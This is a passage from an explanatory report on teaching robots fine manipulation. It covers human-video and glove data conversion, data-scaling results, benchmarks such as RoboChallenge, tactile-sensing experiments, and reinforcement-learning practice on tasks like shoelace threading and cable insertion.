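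Sunday uses a glove instead. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) explains that the company's engineers designed the glove and the robot's hand together, with the same shape and sensor layout. In principle, the robot's hand can then do anything a person can do while wearing the glove. The rest of the body still differs, since people vary in height and reach, and the camera sees a human arm. A program adjusts the movements and images to look as if they came from the robot, and Sunday says this works for 90% of recordings.

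The least intrusive method needs only a camera and bare hands. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) sets out how Alibaba's researchers convert such video. Software first locates the joints and fingertips in three dimensions. It then merges the index and middle fingertips into one imaginary fingertip:

imaginary fingertip = 0.7 × index fingertip + 0.3 × middle fingertip

The distance from the thumb to the imaginary fingertip sets how wide the gripper opens, and the point halfway between them sets the gripper's position. Suppose the index fingertip is 50 millimetres from the thumb, and the middle fingertip is 60 millimetres away in the same direction. The imaginary fingertip is then 53 millimetres from the thumb, so the gripper should open that far.

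Other programs erase the person's arm from the video, fill in the background and draw a robot arm in its place. Doing this for 15 kinds of two-armed robot turned 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of robot data. The extra hours show what the same movements would look like on different robots, but they add no new tasks or homes.

People also work faster than remotely controlled robots. The Qwen Team slowed its human recordings by a factor of about 1.7 to 4, depending on the source, to match the robots' speed. An hour of a person's work can therefore contain as much activity as two to four hours of teleoperation. Because the Chinese price estimates for processed footage and teleoperation are similar per hour, human recordings can provide more activity for the same money.

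The conversion also loses information that matters for shoelaces. If a person steadies the half knot with a spare finger, the conversion removes that finger, and the resulting video shows a knot that stays closed for no visible reason. It loses grip force too. A person's fingertips are about the same distance apart on a rope however hard they press, so a gripper that copies that distance will barely squeeze the rope.

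### Generalist's half a million hours

The startup Generalist has run the largest test of this approach. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. At the time, the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, about as much as Physical Intelligence had collected in six months for its early work. By April 2026, Generalist had over 500,000 hours.

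At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would reach Levine's upper estimate of 1 million hours in about another year. It would need about 2,300 years to reach 1.2 billion hours, which is how long Goldberg calculated it would take to read Qwen's training text. Whether the collection is nearly large enough or far too small still depends on which target is right.

Generalist tried to measure how much each addition helps. It pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement in recordings they had not seen. The error followed a power law:

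*L*(*D*) = (*D*₀ ÷ *D*)^*α*

Here *L* is the prediction error, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*₀ and *α* are constants that Generalist fits to the results for each set of tasks. If *α* were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A company can use a relation like this to estimate what more data will achieve before paying for it, as language model developers do. But the relation predicts errors in movement, and a small error that is harmless in one task can ruin another.

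Generalist also tested real robots, using graders who did not know which model they were watching. More pretraining raised success rates even when each model had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best success rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. In these tests, broad recordings reduced the need for task-specific data but did not remove it.

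In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which needed only about an hour of robot data per task. The company says it pretrained both GEN-1 and GEN-0 without any robot data, using only recordings from devices that people wore. It published average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These match the averages for the only three tasks for which it gives all three figures.

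| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence that recordings of people help than the later rise to 99%, because it comes from comparing versions of GEN-0 with and without pretraining. GEN-1 had more recordings than GEN-0, but also more computing power, practice on robots, additional human guidance and better methods for running the model. The published figures don't show how much of the rise from 64% to 99% came from the recordings.

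If one hour of robot data per task is enough, teaching a robot a thousand chores would take a thousand hours of data, which would cost only $75,000 to $150,000 at the Chinese prices for recorded movement. But Generalist says that some tasks it has tried do not reach 99% success, and the published ones are repetitive jobs of the kind found in a factory or warehouse. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human help. These results show that a robot can learn a job quickly and do it reliably, but not that it could do the same job in somebody's bedroom.

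### Familiar rooms and new ones

Sunday tested this directly while developing ACT-2, the model that folded 99.1% of garments in unfamiliar rooms. It pretrained versions of the model on different shares of its glove recordings, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. It tested how well each version folded in the settings used for fine-tuning and in new settings with different surroundings, objects and starting arrangements. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

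| Share of recordings used in pretraining | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Without pretraining, the robot folded 48 of 50 garments in familiar settings but only seven of 50 in new ones. Someone who saw it only in the laboratory could easily have thought it was nearly finished. Pretraining on about an eighth of the recordings raised the result in new settings to 45 of 50, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

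The later improvements are less certain, because 45, 46 and 48 successes out of 50 could all come from equally good models. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Sunday gives the amounts of data only as percentages of its collection, so they can't be compared with Generalist's hours.

The quality of the recordings mattered a great deal. In a second set of tests, models trained on an eighth of the data succeeded 75.6% of the time when Sunday chose high-quality recordings, and 43.8% when it took an even sample. Models trained on an even sample of half the data succeeded 64.1% of the time. These rates are lower than those in the table for similar amounts of data, and Sunday doesn't explain why. Hours alone are therefore a poor measure of a collection. Generalist also found that quality and variety mattered more than volume, although the eight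 data mixtures it compared differed by less than 5% in prediction error on tests of dexterity.

Sunday then fine-tuned four copies of the pretrained model, each on a single demonstration of a different way to fold. All four could use their new method on a garment they had not seen in fine-tuning. This is impressive, but learning another way to fold a shirt is a much smaller step than learning to tie a shoe.

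### What carries over from one body to another

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, treated people as one more kind of robot. They collected 14 hours of recordings from people wearing a camera on the head and smaller ones on the wrists. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and turned them into a path for a gripper. They didn't try to infer from the video when a gripper should open or close, so the model had to learn that from robot recordings.

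The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on equal parts human and robot data. Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings. The scores for the first two tasks are success rates, and the others measure how many objects the robot put in the right place.

| Task | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
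| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is the clearest example of learning something new. The robot data included putting eggs into cartons but not sorting them, so without human recordings the robot placed them at random. The two tidying tasks are less typical of what a home robot would face, because people had made recordings in the same homes where the researchers tested the robot. A few hours of a person's movements can therefore help a robot in a particular home, but a company would not want to film every customer's kitchen first.

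In this study, the human recordings helped only after the model had learned from varied robot data. They brought no benefit with no robot pretraining or with a quarter of the available variety. The gains became large with three-quarters of the variety and grew again when the researchers added data from other types of robot.

That seems to conflict with Generalist's success without any robot data in pretraining. But Generalist had about 35,000 times as many hours of recordings and designed its own devices to collect them. A model may need less robot data when it has far more human data, or when the recording device resembles the robot's hand, but nobody has separated these two effects.

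Other evidence comes from moving a skill between two robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that learned to fold shirts from recordings of a small, light, two-armed robot. The company then ran the model on a UR5e system, which has two much heavier industrial arms. It had collected no folding data on that system. The technical paper, also called *π0.7* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 80% of attempts.

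For comparison, ten experienced operators controlled the same heavy arms, which they had never used to fold a shirt. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed 90.9% of the task on average, against the model's 85.6%. The model also adapted its movements to the new arms. On the small robot, operators had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms the model approached from straight above, which worked better there. A skill can therefore transfer between very different bodies, though both bodies here were robots with two arms and simple grippers.

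The same model struggled more with a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then used the instructions from several such sessions to train a second policy to give them automatically, so the robot learned the task without any teleoperation.

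Even this task was not completely new. After a long search, the researchers found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, and some related material in a public dataset. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are new in such a large collection. They report that the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time at familiar tasks, but 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot.

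These transfers seem to depend on variety in the training data. Removing the 20% of robot data with the widest range of tasks substantially reduced performance on simple new tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. Because both versions trained on the same amount of data, this is good evidence for collecting data in many homes and on many tasks.

### Lower scores on shared tests

The companies chose the tasks, robots and graders for all these results. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes most of those choices away from developers, who connect their models over the internet to ten real robots of four types. The first set of tasks, Table30, has 30 jobs on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth and plugging in network cables. Each model gets ten attempts at each job, or 300 in all.

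Before each attempt, a tester moves the objects until they line up with a reference picture overlaid on the live camera view. The organizers introduced this rule after finding that the choice of tester could change a model's score considerably. When a model's own developers set out the objects, they noticed where the robot did best and kept using those positions, although the placement looked random. A problem like this can easily arise, though company tests don't necessarily have it.

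In the first results, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in about 43% of attempts when the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each job. A version that had to do many jobs, with only about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded in 18%. Across all the models, the average success rate was 42% for simply picking things up and putting them down, but only 8% for jobs with soft objects.

The Qwen Team later entered a model trained on about 38,100 hours of data, nearly two-thirds of it converted from human video. It placed first among general models with 45%, ahead of the 37% for DM0, which comes from the company behind RoboChallenge. The Qwen model folded the dishcloth in three of ten attempts, which was still more than any other general model in the comparison.

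A low success rate can hide partial progress. The Qwen model never finished wiping the table but earned 72.5 points out of 100 for the stages it completed. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of tests in simulation, one general policy finished fewer than 5% of its tasks under familiar conditions but scored 34 points for progress. These models often choose roughly the right actions but fail when a step needs precise contact, memory or a quick correction.

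Scores on shared tests are rising fast. The best Table30 score rose from a little over 40% to nearly 70% in a year, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). More data may be part of the reason. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the Qwen model scored 35.9%, while *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 57.4% for a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that more data raised the score.

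Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five shared robot tests. In the three months to November 2026, the share of tasks on which the top policy succeeded in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% to 43%. Playground credits the faster progress to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. If general reasoning can raise robot scores this much, a lack of movement recordings can't be the only obstacle. But these systems are slow and expensive, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

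### How both sets of results can be right

The Qwen Team reports both excellent and mediocre results for the same model. In the team's laboratory, after fine-tuning on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from the robot being tested, the model succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts (88.6%) at seven tasks. It folded a towel in four of five attempts. On a different robot, with only 20 demonstrations of towel folding, it completed both folds in three of ten attempts.

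The choice of tasks makes an equally large difference. On Table30, the Qwen model succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at six tasks and failed every attempt at eight others. If the team had published results for only the six best tasks, it could truthfully have reported an average of 97% instead of 45%.

Using one model for many tasks also lowers its score. *DM0* (2026) reports 62% on Table30 with a separately trained model for each task, and 37.3% with one general model. GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task, so its 99% is closer to a result from separately trained models. ACT-2 worked in new rooms without retraining, but its test covered only one chore, which Sunday had spent months improving.

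Whether recordings help also depends on the robot's hardware. Sunday designed its glove to match one robot's hand, so its recordings may be less useful for the standard grippers in RoboChallenge. Even when the robot is the same, the fine-tuning data has to suit the task. Zhidongxi describes a 48-hour contest in which every team used the same robot and pretrained model. One team added more than 100 recordings, but the recordings didn't match the test well, and the team never beat its first-round score.

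Recordings of people already seem able to make a robot reliable at a chosen job, and Sunday's experiment suggests that they can help a robot use one skill in new homes. But the shared tests show that they have not yet produced a robot that can do whatever job it is given. A company can make a robot reliable one chore at a time, but for a robot to do any job, the recordings must also help with tasks that nobody had in mind when making them.

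A more decisive experiment would pretrain several copies of a model on different amounts of human recordings, with no robot data, then train each copy on the same hour of robot data per task. Outsiders would choose the tasks after pretraining and test the robots in homes that none of the recordings showed. If success rose steadily with more recordings on nearly all tasks, the main problem would be collecting enough recordings. If it rose for folding but levelled off for buttons, needles and laces, Brooks would have a much stronger case that the recordings lack something essential.

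Shoelaces would be a particularly good task to include. Google DeepMind trained a robot on 5,133 demonstrations, and it tied a bow in 70% of attempts from an easy starting position. An hour of robot data holds only about 90 demonstrations of 40 seconds each. A robot that could tie unfamiliar shoes with only that hour of robot data would have learned most of the skill from the recordings of people.

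## Does fine handling require a sense of touch?

Brooks argues that robots can't learn fine handling from pictures alone. In September 2025 Holson held a milder version of this view. He listed four weaknesses of robots that learn from demonstrations: they get no force readings at the wrist, do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, have no sense of touch, and are accurate only to a centimetre or more. He then chose 15 chores that he thought would push roboticists past these limits, filmed himself doing them, and offered a medal to the first team whose robot could do each one.

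### Holson's chores

Physical Intelligence announced its attempt in December 2025. The table marks the chores its robots completed within the rules.

| Category | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door (done) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (done) | Turn a sock inside out (done) | Hang up a dress shirt |
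| Tools | Clean a window (done) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (done) | Use a key (done) |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag (done) | Peel an orange |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (done) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (done) | Wash a greasy pan (done) |

Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, with under nine hours of recordings for most chores. Their grippers could not handle the shirt or the orange, although a robot did peel the orange with a metal tool. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 chores, probably including the orange.

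Holson had expected that robots would not manage the hardest chores for a year or more. He was even more surprised that the robots had no force sensors. He told Scientific American he had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter "would require force inputs", but that more demonstrations were apparently enough. He also shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

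His explanation is that a camera on the wrist lets a robot see force indirectly. The rubber on the robot's fingers bends when they grip something, and bread sinks under a knife. Suppose the smallest movement the camera can detect is one millimetre. If bread gives a millimetre for every half newton, the robot can judge its push to within about half a newton. If a plastic plug gives a millimetre for every 50 newtons, the robot could push with 40 newtons and see no change in the plug. Soft fingertips help because they bend even when the object doesn't, but the camera has to be able to see them.

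A medal is weaker evidence than a success rate, because a team needs only one uncut video and the robot can take ten times as long as Holson did. Some readers also complained that the cleaning robots were waving a sponge around without cleaning much. Holson responded in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* with a harder set of chores, which includes wiping up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue.

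One version of the key chore was still unclaimed when Holson published his second set. Someone drops a bunch of keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to turn the right key around and put it in the lock without using its other hand. This is closer to what people do by feel than picking the key up from a table, as Physical Intelligence's robot did.

### Learning to predict force

*FACT* took the opposite approach and made force a central part of training. The researchers collected a dataset called EgoForce, about 2,000 hours of recordings of some 1,000 people doing 1,000 tasks. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and gloves with 12 pressure sensors on each fingertip and 60 on each palm. To convert the readings to newtons, the researchers pressed on the gloves with an air-filled bladder at known pressures and multiplied each pressure by the sensor's area. These sensors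 can't measure sideways force, so they record how hard a finger presses on a lace but not how hard the lace drags across it.

Like Physical Intelligence's models, FACT uses flow matching to turn random numbers into movements in ten steps. Two networks share the work:

1. A network with about 5 billion parameters takes the first six steps, using the camera images. It also predicts what the cameras will see next and how points on the hands will move.
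2. A network with 65 million parameters takes the last four steps, using readings from the robot's fingertips. Over the same four steps, it turns a second set of random numbers into a forecast of the force on each fingertip.

Suppose the random number for one joint is −2 and the right movement is 10. After six perfect steps the number has reached 5.2, and the smaller network adds the remaining 4.8, or a different amount if the fingertips detect something unexpected. This network works out force and movement together, so each can affect the other. For example, if it forecasts no force on a finger that should be holding a lace, it can change the movement. The robot doesn't try to match the forecast forces directly.

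Each plan covers 0.8 seconds. The larger network runs once per plan, but the smaller one revises the rest of the plan every 0.2 seconds, so the robot can respond to a lost grip without waiting for the larger network to run again.

The researchers pretrained FACT on EgoForce and 100 hours of robot recordings. They then fine-tuned it for each of ten tasks on 10 robot demonstrations and 90 recordings of people. The robot had two arms and five-fingered hands. They compared FACT with π0.5, which had no touch input, and with a model that uses touch, described in *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They also tested one version of FACT that did not predict force and another whose pretraining left out the force readings from people's gloves.

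All the results below are out of ten. They count successful attempts, except that the music rows give the average number of clean notes and the last row counts attempts in which the robot turned the dial.

| Task | π0.5 | T-Rex | FACT, no force prediction | FACT, no human force data | Full FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a lab pipette | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Unscrew a test-tube cap | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
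| Open a small flip cap | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Tie shoelaces | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuffle cards | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hold three objects at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Use a screwdriver | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Play a harp | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Play a xylophone | 0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn a pipette's dial | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Of the five models in the table, only the full one tied a bow, succeeding twice in ten attempts. Two other versions of FACT, both of which predicted force, also tied bows. One that did not predict how points on the hands would move tied two in ten attempts, and one fine-tuned on the ten robot demonstrations alone tied one. If the full model and a version that never tied a bow were equally good, two successes in their 20 combined attempts would both go to the full model about 24% of the time. The full model's true success rate at tying bows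 could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test-tube result is much stronger, since eight successes against none would almost never happen by chance. Over the seven tasks scored as success or failure, the full model succeeded 29 times in 70, compared with 10 times without force prediction and nine times without human force data.

The researchers say the first pinch is critical in tying shoelaces. If the fingertips miss the lace, the camera images don't show the mistake, and a policy without force feedback continues the crossing and looping motions with an empty hand. A touch sensor could detect the empty grip immediately.

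These results are good evidence that force data helps a robot learn to use touch, but weaker evidence that the robot needs touch, because every version of FACT, and T-Rex as well, had working touch sensors. Only π0.5 had none, and it was also handicapped by a limit of 32 output numbers, which forced the researchers to compress the positions of each hand's 22 joints into ten. Google DeepMind's camera-only robot succeeded at tying bows much more often than FACT did, although it learned from 5,133 demonstrations.

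### Adding touch can make a robot worse

*TouchGuide*, from January 2026, tests a simpler approach, feeding touch readings into an existing policy, π0.5. With cameras alone, π0.5 threaded a lace through four eyelets in four of 20 attempts after training on 100 demonstrations. With touch as an extra input, it succeeded just as often, but its average score over five tasks fell from 35.9% to 30.3%.

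The researchers suggest that a policy may learn to rely mainly on pictures because touch readings barely change during much of a task. That could explain why touch didn't help, but not why scores fell. Scores probably fell because, with few demonstrations, an extra input gives the policy more coincidental patterns to learn.

The researchers got better results by leaving π0.5 unchanged and adding a second model that scores its proposed movements. They trained this model on pairs of observations and movements. Some pairs came from the same moment in a demonstration and others from different moments, and the model learned to tell them apart. It converts what the robot sees and feels into a list of numbers, **o**, and the movement into another list, **a**, each scaled to length 1. The score is

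*s* = **o** · **a**

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During the last steps of flow matching, the program nudges the movement to raise the score.

With this guidance the robot threaded the lace in seven of 20 attempts, and its average over the five tasks rose to 58.0%. The three extra successes at lacing could be luck, but the robot improved more at passing a potato chip from one gripper to the other, going from five successes to 12.

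Touch seems to account for much of the improvement, but only in combination with sight. On three of the tasks, π0.5 averaged about 41% without guidance from the scoring model. With guidance, it averaged 43.5% when the scoring model used only pictures, 43.3% when it used only touch, and 62.5% when it used both.

Niu and colleagues also found that touch can help or hurt a policy, depending on how the policy uses it. Adding touch to π0.5 in a simple way cut its average score over 12 tasks from 17% to 6%. Their own model was designed to react quickly to touch, and removing touch from it cut its average score over six tasks from 65% to 42%. These averages include partial credit on some tasks and are based on 16 attempts per task.

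Even policies designed for touch don't always benefit from it. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two camera-only policies with versions that add touch, using 30 attempts at each of four tasks, and found no meaningful improvement. When tightening a screw with an Allen key, the camera-only policy π0.5 succeeded 17 times, while FTP-1, a touch policy built on it, succeeded three times.

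Part of the trouble was that the key naturally slips a little in the gripper, and the touch policies often stopped turning when they detected a slip, even though the screw was still loose. They also failed to learn some useful habits from the demonstrations, such as feeling around for the holes when plugging in a charger. The sensors covered only the inner fingertips, so the robot couldn't feel the backs of its fingers hitting things.

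It is also unclear whether a model needs touch data in pretraining. The FACT experiments suggest that it helps a lot. But *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports that a model without touch pretraining averaged 71.3% on four real tasks, compared with 62.5% for FTP-1, which was pretrained on a large collection of touch data. How a model combines touch with vision may matter as much as the amount of touch data it has learned from.

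### Cameras and touch on the same robot

Holson's explanation depends on wrist cameras, so a fair test should vary the wrist camera and touch separately. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) did this with one robot arm at the Toyota Research Institute in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They trained every version with the same method and the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, and every version also had two cameras that were not on the wrist. The table gives successes out of 60.

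| Task | No wrist camera or touch | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker from an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Insert a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

The wrist camera roughly doubled the number of successes, which supports Holson's explanation. Touch without a wrist camera led to even more successes, although for the plug the difference could be due to chance. Adding touch to a robot that already had a wrist camera raised its success rate by 17 to 22 percentage points.

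In two of the tasks, the version with both did slightly worse than the one with touch alone. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck in training could explain the difference.

Touch made less difference when the cameras had a good view. The robot put a rigid block in a box in 15 of 25 attempts with or without touch. But touch helped the robot put a straw through the hole in a cup lid, even though the hole was in plain view. Success rose from 26 to 39 out of 60 attempts. A small error in how the gripper holds a straw can put its tip in the wrong place.

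Touch also helps when two situations look the same but require different actions. *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, includes a test where a robot lifts light and heavy objects that look identical on camera. Camera-only policies tended to use an average grip, while policies with touch learned a different grip for each weight.

Xiang and colleagues created a similar problem with doorknobs. They trained robots on a knob that unlocked after a 60-degree turn, then tested them on identical-looking knobs that needed 72 or 80 degrees. The camera-only policies turned every knob by about the same amount. Their success rate fell by half at 72 degrees and to almost zero at 80. One policy with touch turned the knob further when necessary, and succeeded in 80% of attempts at 72 degrees and 53% at 80 degrees. Another policy with touch, FTP-1, did not adapt, so having the sensor was not enough.

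Cameras therefore seem to be enough for folding, placing large objects and spreading soft food, either because the robot can see whether a step is working or because small errors do little harm. Touch helps most when the contact is hidden, when the fit is tight, or when the robot has to respond to something it can't see, such as weight or resistance. When a robot ties a bow, it can see the crossed laces from above, but its fingers often hide the pinch and the small gap for the second loop.

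### Touch for training, cameras for use

A robot might also need touch only while it is learning. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), researchers trained a policy with both cameras and touch, then used it to teach a second policy that had only cameras. The second policy learned to produce movements like its teacher's without predicting what the touch sensors would have read.

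On four real tasks, this raised the camera-only policy's average success rate by 22.5 percentage points, to within 3.75 points of its teacher's. The pictures must have contained much of the information the robot needed, but the policy had not learned to use it through ordinary training. If the method works more widely, a company could put delicate touch sensors on a few training robots and sell cheaper ones with only cameras. The method wouldn't help with Xiang's doorknobs, because the pictures don't show how far each knob must turn.

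Nobody has yet run a comparison like Yang's on shoelaces. Researchers could record several thousand demonstrations on a robot with wrist cameras and touch sensors, using operators who can feel what the robot touches. They could then train versions with and without touch on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 of them, and test each version on unfamiliar shoes. If the camera-only version caught up with more demonstrations, touch would mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If it levelled off at a lower success rate, Brooks would be right that pictures leave out something the robot needs.

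The test would have to be far larger than FACT's. Researchers would need about 290 attempts with each robot to reliably tell one that ties 70% of bows from one that ties 80%.

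## Can robots improve by practising?

Better recordings and a sense of touch help a robot copy people more closely. Language models went beyond copying in mathematics by making millions of attempts that a program could score. If robots can also learn by trial and error at a reasonable cost, their slow and inexact feedback will hold them back only temporarily, and they should improve as companies build more robots. The feedback problem will last much longer if practice stays expensive or helps only with the chore that a robot practised.

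### Practising with shoelaces

ByteDance's lacing robot started with a policy trained to imitate recordings of people threading laces by remote control. This policy succeeded in 45.7% of attempts. *GR-RL* attributes the failures partly to the recordings. Even experienced operators hesitated, missed the eyelet and tried again, and the policy learned to do the same.

The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how close an attempt was to success. Most of the recordings ended in success, so to get examples of failure, they marked each moment when an operator had to retry and treated everything up to that moment as a failed attempt. A recording with three retries provided one success and three failures.

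The critic's estimate dropped suddenly when the lace missed the eyelet. The researchers removed the movements that led to large drops in the estimate and retrained the policy on the rest, which raised its success rate to 61.6%. They also tried a simpler network that predicted how much of the recording had gone by, but it often failed to detect misses of a few millimetres, and its prediction barely changed when the robot put the lace down to get a better grip.

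Next, they added a mirrored copy of every recording, swapping left and right in the camera images, the movements and the instructions. This doubled the data without new recordings, and success rose to 72.7%.

The robot then practised, receiving a reward of 1 if it threaded the lace through the correct eyelet and put it down on the table, and 0 otherwise. Flow matching begins with random numbers, and a small network learned to choose the ones that tended to lead to success. Different starting numbers lead to different movements, but most of these still resemble something a person did. Adding random changes to the movements themselves would have taught the robot little, because a change of a few millimetres usually makes the lace miss the hole. After practice, the success rate reached 83.3%.

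Practice therefore contributed 10.6 percentage points of the robot's 37.6-point gain, and better use of the recordings contributed the other 27. But practice removed almost two-fifths of the failures that remained.

The robot needed few attempts to improve. ByteDance's announcement of *GR-RL* mentions about 150, but it omits 673 earlier attempts used to prepare the critic, so the total was about 820. The robot got worse during the first few updates, then improved. Its average success rate over 24 attempts later passed 90%, higher than the 83.3% in the final test, but luck could easily explain that difference over so few attempts.

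The reward covered one eyelet at a time. If the 83.3% success rate is also per eyelet, the robot would get through six in a row without a failure only about a third of the time.

The robot could lace shoes of different colours and sizes, but practising did not make it better at anything else. The improvement was in the small network, and the researchers had not yet found a way to pass it on to the general policy. The robot's behaviour could also become unstable during practice. One possible reason is that it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which movements helped. DeepSeek's training rule has the same weakness, but it can average over millions of attempts.

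### Learning from mistakes and corrections

A policy can learn to tell poor movements from good ones, rather than discarding the poor ones. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a model this way. The robot attempts a chore, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct a mistake.

A separate network learns from these attempts to predict how much longer the robot will need. Each step costs one point and a failure costs many, so the predicted value *V* of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a movement is

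*A* = rewards during the movement + *V*(afterwards) − *V*(before)

Suppose that each step lasts one second and that the network estimates a fold will take another 60 seconds. If the robot straightens a sleeve in the next second and the estimate falls to 50, the advantage is −1 − 50 + 60 = +9. If the robot drops the sleeve and the estimate rises to 75, the advantage is −1 − 75 + 60 = −16.

The program labels each movement "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for that chore, and "negative" otherwise. It always labels human corrections "positive". The policy then trains on all the movements, with the label as part of its instructions. When the robot is working, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces movements like those with that label in training.

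The company tested this on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. For button-up shirts and espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90% for every chore except the shirts, although some stages of the box task fell slightly below that. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

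Practice with T-shirts and shorts provides the best evidence that a robot can learn without corrections. Four robots made a total of 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no operator stepping in. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the two rounds together increased successes per hour by 50%. Boxes were harder, and each round included 360 attempts with corrections as well as 600 without help. The robot was slower after the first round, but after the second its output was twice what it had been originally.

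In another test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a flat position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, the practice took at most 67 hours of robot time. That is a short time to largely correct a specific error, but the test involved only one shirt in one starting position.

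Amin and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization, the method that DeepSeek's group-relative rule is based on, on the same recordings, and it did much worse. Such methods require the probability that the policy assigned to each choice. A language model computes this directly for every token, but flow matching offers no easy way to compute it for movements. Robotics teams that borrow the idea of practice from mathematics therefore often have to change the method.

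### Practising only the hardest seconds

Many jobs have only a few difficult seconds. A robot may pick up a screwdriver easily but then fail to fit the tip into a tiny screw. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published a method for practising only the difficult part. *RL Token* (2026) describes tests on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The difficult part of each usually lasts 5 to 20 seconds.

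The large robot model stays fixed during practice. An added network compresses the model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers called the RL (reinforcement learning) token. One small network uses this list to estimate how well a movement will turn out. Another adjusts the movements that the large model proposes, with a penalty for changing them too much. During training, the program hides the large model's proposal half the time, because otherwise the second network might just repeat it. These networks are small enough to learn on the robot, with hundreds of updates a second.

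In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the robot made 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. The Ethernet cable task needed only 15 minutes of data, but the whole session took two hours. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, so faster resets would save far more time than faster learning.

Before practice, the robot's median time to plug in the cable was about 4.6 seconds. Practice cut this to 1.3 seconds. People controlling the robot took 2.9 seconds. Half of the practised robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration.

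The robot also found a new technique. Before practice, it would approach the socket, back away and try again. Afterwards, it pushed the plug in smoothly, and if the plug caught, it kept up the pressure and wiggled it. None of the demonstrations included this technique. A policy that learned only from human corrections succeeded about as often, but its speed improved much less. These results are the best evidence here that practice can take a robot beyond what people showed it.

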